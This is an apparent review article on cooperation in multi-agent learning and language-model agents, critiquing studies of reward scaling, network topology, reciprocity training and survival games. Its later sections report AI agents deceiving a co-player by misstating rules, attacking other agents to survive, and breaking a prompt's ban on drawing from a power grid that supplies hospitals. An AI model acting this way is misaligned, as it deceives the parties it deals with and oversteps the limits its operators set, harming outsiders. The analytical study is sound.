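A social dilemma is still a social dilemma after every payoff is multiplied by ten. The signs of greed and fear don't change, and the self-interest level in the prisoner's dilemma above stays at 3/4. But Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that some methods for promoting cooperation stop working after such a change.

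Some methods let agents reward or penalise one another. One of these, MATE, uses tokens of fixed value. Two cooperators gain two tokens each, a lone cooperator gains one, and a lone defector loses one. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, a token worth 1 raises the lone cooperator's payoff to −2, just enough to match mutual defection. If all the game's payoffs are ten times larger, the same token is too small to matter, because the lone cooperator gets −29 but would get −20 by defecting.

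Altmann and colleagues trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin Games with two and four players, and a twelve-player Harvest. They ran each experiment 20 times, with rewards that changed over 4,000 rounds of training in one of four ways:

- a steady rise to five times the original size
- a decay to about 2% of the original size
- a stepwise rise that began at ten times the original size
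- repeated swings that became smaller over time.

MATE cooperated well with the original rewards in the Coin Games and Harvest. When the rewards changed, it continued to cooperate well only in Harvest when they rose steadily, and in some cases it did worse than agents with no added incentives. Token size can't fully explain this, because MATE also failed when rewards shrank and a token of 1 was more than large enough. LIO, which learns how much to reward others, remained effective only in the four-player Coin Game. Inequity-averse agents with the weights from the 2018 study never beat ordinary learners in the Coin Games.

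The change in scale did not affect the ordinary learners because the training procedure rescaled their returns to the same average and spread after each round. Without this step, a similar group might have responded to the change, and a reader could have mistaken that response for a change in willingness to cooperate.

The researchers' method, DRIVE, kept agents cooperating under all four schedules, apart from brief dips when the swings took rewards close to zero. Its agents exchange reward differences instead of fixed amounts. If one agent repeatedly exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the defector receives S and the cooperator receives T. Cooperating is then the better choice in a single round. The exchange makes DRIVE robust to changes in reward scale, but it also removes the dilemma from the rewards the agents learn from, and it depends on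 agents reporting their rewards honestly.

### Who meets whom, and what they know

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, kept the game and the learning algorithm the same and varied the connections between agents. Each of 32 agents had its own Q-network and played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours, seeing only the co-player's previous move. They generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran each network for 100,000 rounds.

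Agents with more neighbours defected more. When each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being connected, giving each agent over six neighbours on average, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues compare having more neighbours to lowering the discount factor. With their payoffs, an agent facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating if the discount factor is above 0.2. But an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less to gain from keeping a retaliating co-player cooperative.

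Defection also became more common as the average path between agents shortened, even when the average number of neighbours stayed at four. In these networks, mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and reached over 90% in runs where it was shorter than 3. The proposed reason is that defection spreads faster through a closely connected population. But the researchers shortened the paths by rewiring links at random. This also breaks up clusters of agents that are all neighbours of one another, so path length may not be the only cause.

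Weng and Lee state in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their experiments agents on a random network cooperated about as much as agents on a grid, even though random links make paths much shorter. Only a "small-world" network, which adds long-distance links to a locally connected one, had low cooperation throughout. The effect of a network's structure therefore seems to depend on how the agents learn.

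In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners from the whole population. Agents saw the last 1, 5 or 10 moves of each candidate, with or without a number that identified it. Each of the six combinations ran 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

| Past moves visible | Mutual cooperation when agents could identify one another |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30% |
| 5 | Above 50% |
| 10 | Above 50% |

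When agents could not see identities, the number of past moves they saw made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation. When they saw identities but only one past move, cooperation was significantly lower than in the other conditions. Son and colleagues attribute this lower cooperation to a difference in how much defectors and cooperators have to learn. A defector needs to identify only one easy victim and keep choosing it, whereas a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector among them. With a longer record of moves, the cooperator can apply what it has learned about one defector to others that behave the same way.

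The agents had the same rewards and learning algorithm in all six conditions. The result in the condition with identities and one past move came from what the agents could observe, but a researcher who saw only that condition might conclude that letting agents choose their partners does little to increase cooperation.

### A checklist for reading results

These checks help to tell a finding about agents from a product of the set-up:

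- **Does selfishness pay?** Compare selfish and cooperative policies in the same game. If the selfish agents would earn more by cooperating whatever their co-players did, they have a learning problem.
- **Can the agents do better at all?** Train them on a shared reward. If the group still does badly, poor coordination or lack of skill may be the cause.
- **Does group size matter?** Start with one agent and add others gradually, noting when the behaviour changes.
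- **Does reciprocity need memory?** Train agents without memory. If they reciprocate equally well, the current observation may reveal past moves.
- **Does the scale of the rewards matter?** Multiply all rewards by the same positive number. The dilemma stays the same, so a change in behaviour comes from the learning method or its incentives.
- **Do training choices matter?** Try separate networks and different amounts of exploration, and report how often agents cooperate as well as whether cooperation rises or falls.
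- **Do encounters and information matter?** Change who meets whom and what agents know about one another while keeping the payoffs fixed.

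## Do language-model agents behave the same way?

Unlike the agents in Gathering and the Coin Game, which began training with no learned tendencies, a language model starts with tendencies learned from human text and from its developer's training, and these often favour cooperation. This raises the questions of whether training on a game's rewards removes that cooperation, and whether models attack or defect even without such training.

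Most of the evidence comes from small models or from models that newer ones have replaced. The trained agents described here have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the untrained models date from 2024 and 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Dividing coins and other goods

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to rely on what they had read about the game. In another, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, depending on its type, and both agents can see all the values.

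Trust-and-Split adds conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, and each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The game then reveals both hands, so each agent can see before the next round whether the other lied about its hand.

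Two agents earn the most if they report their hands honestly and let the one with the winning hand take every coin. That agent gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth either 50 points or 5, for an average of 27.5. The rules of the three games imply these payoffs per round:

| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, co-player is greedy | Agent is greedy, co-player cooperates | Both are greedy |
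|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 25 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

All three games are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to defect in Trust-and-Split is small. If an agent with the losing hand asks for every coin, it gains five coins worth 5 points to it, and a cooperative co-player loses 50 points.

### What reward training does to cooperation

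The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares a game's return with the average return of similar games. Each agent learned only from its own reward. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Split No-Comm, agents asked for as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less than their co-player did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

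The prisoner's dilemma is the only game in which training clearly removed cooperation that the models already had. In that game, all the models began with more reward than two constant defectors would get, then drifted toward defection. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy pairs before falling back, while Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play.

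The cause is the same as for small networks. Training on human text gives a language model a different starting policy, but the update still leaves out the co-player's reward. When the researchers trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards instead, pairs in Trust-and-Split averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. Greedy pairs averaged 27.5. When a greedy agent met a cooperative one, the greedy agent earned 50.6 and the cooperative one 17.5.

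These scores show that an agent may gain little by exploiting another. The greedy agent earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperative agent in the same place, while its co-player lost 32.4. Fear was a much stronger incentive than greed, because a cooperative agent facing a greedy one earned 10 points less than a greedy agent would have. The cooperative agent also earned less than the 25 points the rules allow, probably because it sometimes asked for fewer than ten coins when it had the winning hand.

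### A small model that misled a larger one

Two greedy agents have little reason to lie in Trust-and-Split, since each asks for every coin regardless of what the other says. Lying is more useful against a co-player that believes what it hears. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion, whose weights they kept frozen. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. As training continued, the small model's reward rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell.

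One of the trained agent's tactics was to misstate the rules. For example, if it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one exchange the researchers examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the trained agent was deceiving it.

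This is strong evidence of exploitation, because one agent's gain came with the other's loss and the tactic relied on a specific weakness. But the researchers set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort, and it couldn't learn from one game to the next. They ran this experiment with three random seeds. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model also set to low effort, exploitation began after about 150 steps. Neither experiment tests whether more reasoning would have exposed the false claims.

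### Training language models to reciprocate

The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, whose added term favours actions that help a co-player when play has gone well for the agent and harm it when play has gone badly. They also made agents play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, the resulting agents had these average scores:

| Co-player | Advantage Alignment agent | Co-player's score |
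|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperative agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The averages combine six runs in which agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and two in which they became greedy. If the greedy pairs averaged 27.5, the cooperative pairs must have averaged about 46.

The two failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents seemed to exploit cooperative ones. If the greedy agents from those runs did as well against cooperative agents as ordinary greedy agents did, earning 50.6 and leaving their co-players 17.5, then the six successful agents would have averaged about 43 and their co-players about 44, so the successful agents would not have exploited cooperators.

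The result held in a stricter test, in which the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new, selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate rather than exploit them, even though the same kind of training had produced agents that exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

When the researchers removed the Advantage Alignment term but still had agents play earlier versions of themselves, all three runs ended with greedy play. An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

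The method still needs information about the co-player's rewards during training, although the finished agent does not. It worked only with Qwen 2.5 models. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, broke down and the model produced malformed text.

### Steering what another language model learns

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model can exploit the way another learns. Its method, ShapeLLM, follows the design of Shaper. The shaping agent plays five 20-round games between updates. Its prompt includes the last pair of moves and a count of each earlier outcome, which replace Shaper's built-in memory.

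Both agents were copies of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average rewards per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

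In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive co-player ended up cooperating almost constantly while the shaping agent almost always defected. As with M-FOS, the co-player earned less than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaping agent also succeeded when the co-player initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time, but it had to cooperate for longer before exploiting the co-player.

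In the Stag Hunt, the same method helped both players, because the shaping agent's own reward was highest when they hunted stag together. Without shaping, both players ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs. Shaping also led both players to cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaping agent extra reward for mutual cooperation.

When the researchers gave a naive learner a summary of all the moves in the current game, it still did not shape its co-player, so extra information alone does not explain the shaping agent's success. The experiment made little use of language, because each agent could respond only with a single word or letter for its move. It shows that a small language model can learn to shape another, but it did not test whether conversation would make this easier or harder.

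### Training against exploitative opponents

Reciprocity is one way to protect an agent. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to build protection into the reward instead. Their method, SEPO, trains an agent to maximise

J = u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's own payoff and each λ sets the weight of a penalty. The penalty e measures how much more than a fair payoff a fixed set of adversaries earns against the agent. The other two cover harmful collusion, c, and costs to the wider group or to outsiders, x.

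The paper calls e exploitability, but e covers only those adversaries, so it is narrower than exploitability in the strict sense. It also penalises an agent for being easy to exploit, so an agent that exploits a weaker co-player receives a penalty only if its behaviour also counts as collusion or as an outside cost.

Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, were first trained to imitate examples of good strategies, then trained with SEPO. The table gives the adversaries' advantage at each stage, so lower numbers are better. The two models played different versions of the negotiation game.

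| Game | Gemma: original | Gemma: after imitation | Gemma: after SEPO | Qwen: original | Qwen: after imitation | Qwen: after SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

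In Arumugam and colleagues' figures, imitation made agents easier to exploit in four of the eight cases and harder to exploit in the other four, although they say it consistently made agents easier to exploit. SEPO left agents harder to exploit than the original model in four cases. In poker, the adversaries' advantage over Qwen was zero partway through training but had risen above its original level by the end. The paper's text gives Gemma's result in the prisoner's dilemma as 0.625 at every stage, which disagrees with the paper's table.

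It is unclear how much the penalties contributed. SEPO uses GRPO, which compares each copy of a game with the average of the group. If every copy has the same penalty P, the comparison is

(uᵢ − P) − (ū − P) = uᵢ − ū,

where uᵢ is the payoff in copy i and ū is the group's average. The penalty disappears and has no effect on learning. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say that they solve it by estimating the adversaries' advantage separately for each copy. Yet the algorithm they print subtracts one shared penalty from every copy, and it would still cancel. Their main results also include no agent trained on payoff alone, the comparison that would show whether the penalties helped.

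### Attacks by models without game training

Models that have never trained on a game's rewards may still attack if the situation described to them seems to call for it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

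In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source. An agent that stands still uses one unit per step, so it would last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent immediately would roughly double that, without the aiming skill that Gathering requires. The researchers repeated the test after adding a sentence to the prompt that told each model it was a player in a simulation game.

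| Model | Attacked, basic prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some models attacked without any reward training, but most of those tested did not. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but its results don't support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

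The percentages also look more precise than they are. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials, and even its drop to one attack with the "game" prompt would have a p-value of about 0.08.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of scarcity, because it had no matching two-agent trials with plenty of energy. In a longer simulation that did contain energy sources, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents still sometimes attacked.

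### A shared battery and a forbidden power grid

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) gives models a way to survive that harms people outside the game. Four copies of the same model try to stay powered for 13 turns, and each needs 12.5 units of power to do so. They can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery. They can also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, but the prompt forbids this because the grid supplies hospitals and homes.

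In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. All four can survive if each draws 2.5 units. In the plentiful condition, each starts with 30 units, more than twice what it needs. The researchers tested 11 models, with ten runs in each condition. The table shows seven of them, with the average number of times per run that the four agents together used the grid.

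| Model | Grid uses, plentiful power | Grid uses, scarce power | Agents surviving, scarce power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

The three heaviest users of the grid used it more when power was scarce, but they still used it about 20 to 27 times per run when they had more power than they needed. Grid use depended much more on the choice of model than on the amount of power available.

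An agent harms its co-players by taking too much from the battery. Using the grid harms outsiders instead, so it does not exploit a co-player in the sense used for the other games. Because the grid never runs out, an agent that uses it can leave more of the battery for its co-players.

By this standard, some of the models that Mohammadi and Yavari call ethical did badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used the grid, but fewer than half of its agents survived when power was scarce. The study's totals imply that its groups drew all 10 units from the battery, enough for all four agents if shared equally. The same is true of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. If two agents each took 5 units, nothing would remain for the other two, which fits survival rates near 50%. These agents mostly obeyed the ban on harming people, but some probably took more than their share of the battery's power.

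### How much the prompts explain

In both studies, the prompt tells agents a good deal about what to care about. The basic prompt in the Sugarscape study sets no goal, but it warns agents that they will die without energy, describes killing others as a way to get it and asks at every step whether they want to attack. In preliminary tests, softer wording for the attack that avoided the word "kill" made little difference. The "game" sentence seemed to matter more than that wording for two models, but not at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-4o has a survival instinct, as the paper claims, a single sentence may largely suppress it.

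The battery study goes further by telling each agent that its "primary goal" is to survive by maintaining its power. This could explain why some models kept collecting power long after they had enough. The prompt also warns agents not to spend too long negotiating because every turn uses power. Agents almost never gave each other power, but this is weak evidence that they are unwilling to cooperate, because the prompt discourages the conversations that might lead to cooperation.

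Mohammadi and Yavari also tested the effect of the prompt directly. They added two statements, one telling agents that they feel guilty after using the grid and another that they feel satisfied after giving or receiving power. Grid use fell in every case they tested:

| Model and condition | Original prompt | With the two statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful power | 24.7 | 2.7 |
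| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce power | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful power | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce power | 31.3 | 20.8 |

The researchers preferred a system that sends an agent a message about guilt only after it has used the grid. They report that agents told about guilt in advance sometimes planned to use the grid and make amends later. When power was scarce, the delayed messages worked much better than the simple prompt for Qwen, reducing grid use to 6.9 uses, and about as well for Gemini (8.2 uses). When power was plentiful, they worked less well than the simple prompt for Gemini (4.8 uses).

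Prompts can also determine behaviour almost completely. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated hunter-gatherers that could hunt together, share food, rob and fight. Each agent's prompt made it selfish, loyal to its family, kind to those who reciprocated or kind to everyone. The researchers acknowledge that individual agents acted as they did because of these instructions, so a robbery by a selfish agent is not evidence of the model's own tendencies.

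The prompts did not determine which type would survive and reproduce. Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did poorly, while those that helped everyone and those that helped reciprocators had the most stable results. Zhou and colleagues set the individual behaviour and measured how each group fared. The Sugarscape and battery studies measure individual behaviour itself, so a change of wording that alters it is a much more serious problem for them.

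### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

The successor to the Melting Pot contest tested language-model agents with strangers in text-based games. The contest was held in 2024, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reported the results in December 2025. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small and now old. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions it had to answer before acting.

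In the contest's five types of situation, agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, which left less room to win by exploiting strangers than in the 2023 contest. They also included some uncooperative strangers to test whether agents could protect themselves.

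Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five clearly beat the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, and most did about as well as it or worse. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them.

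The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some made selfish decisions, but others lost track of the task or failed to follow the strategy their designers had written. A low score could therefore come from incompetence as easily as from selfishness. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the public scenarios used during development, which suggests the designers had tuned their code to those situations and co-players.
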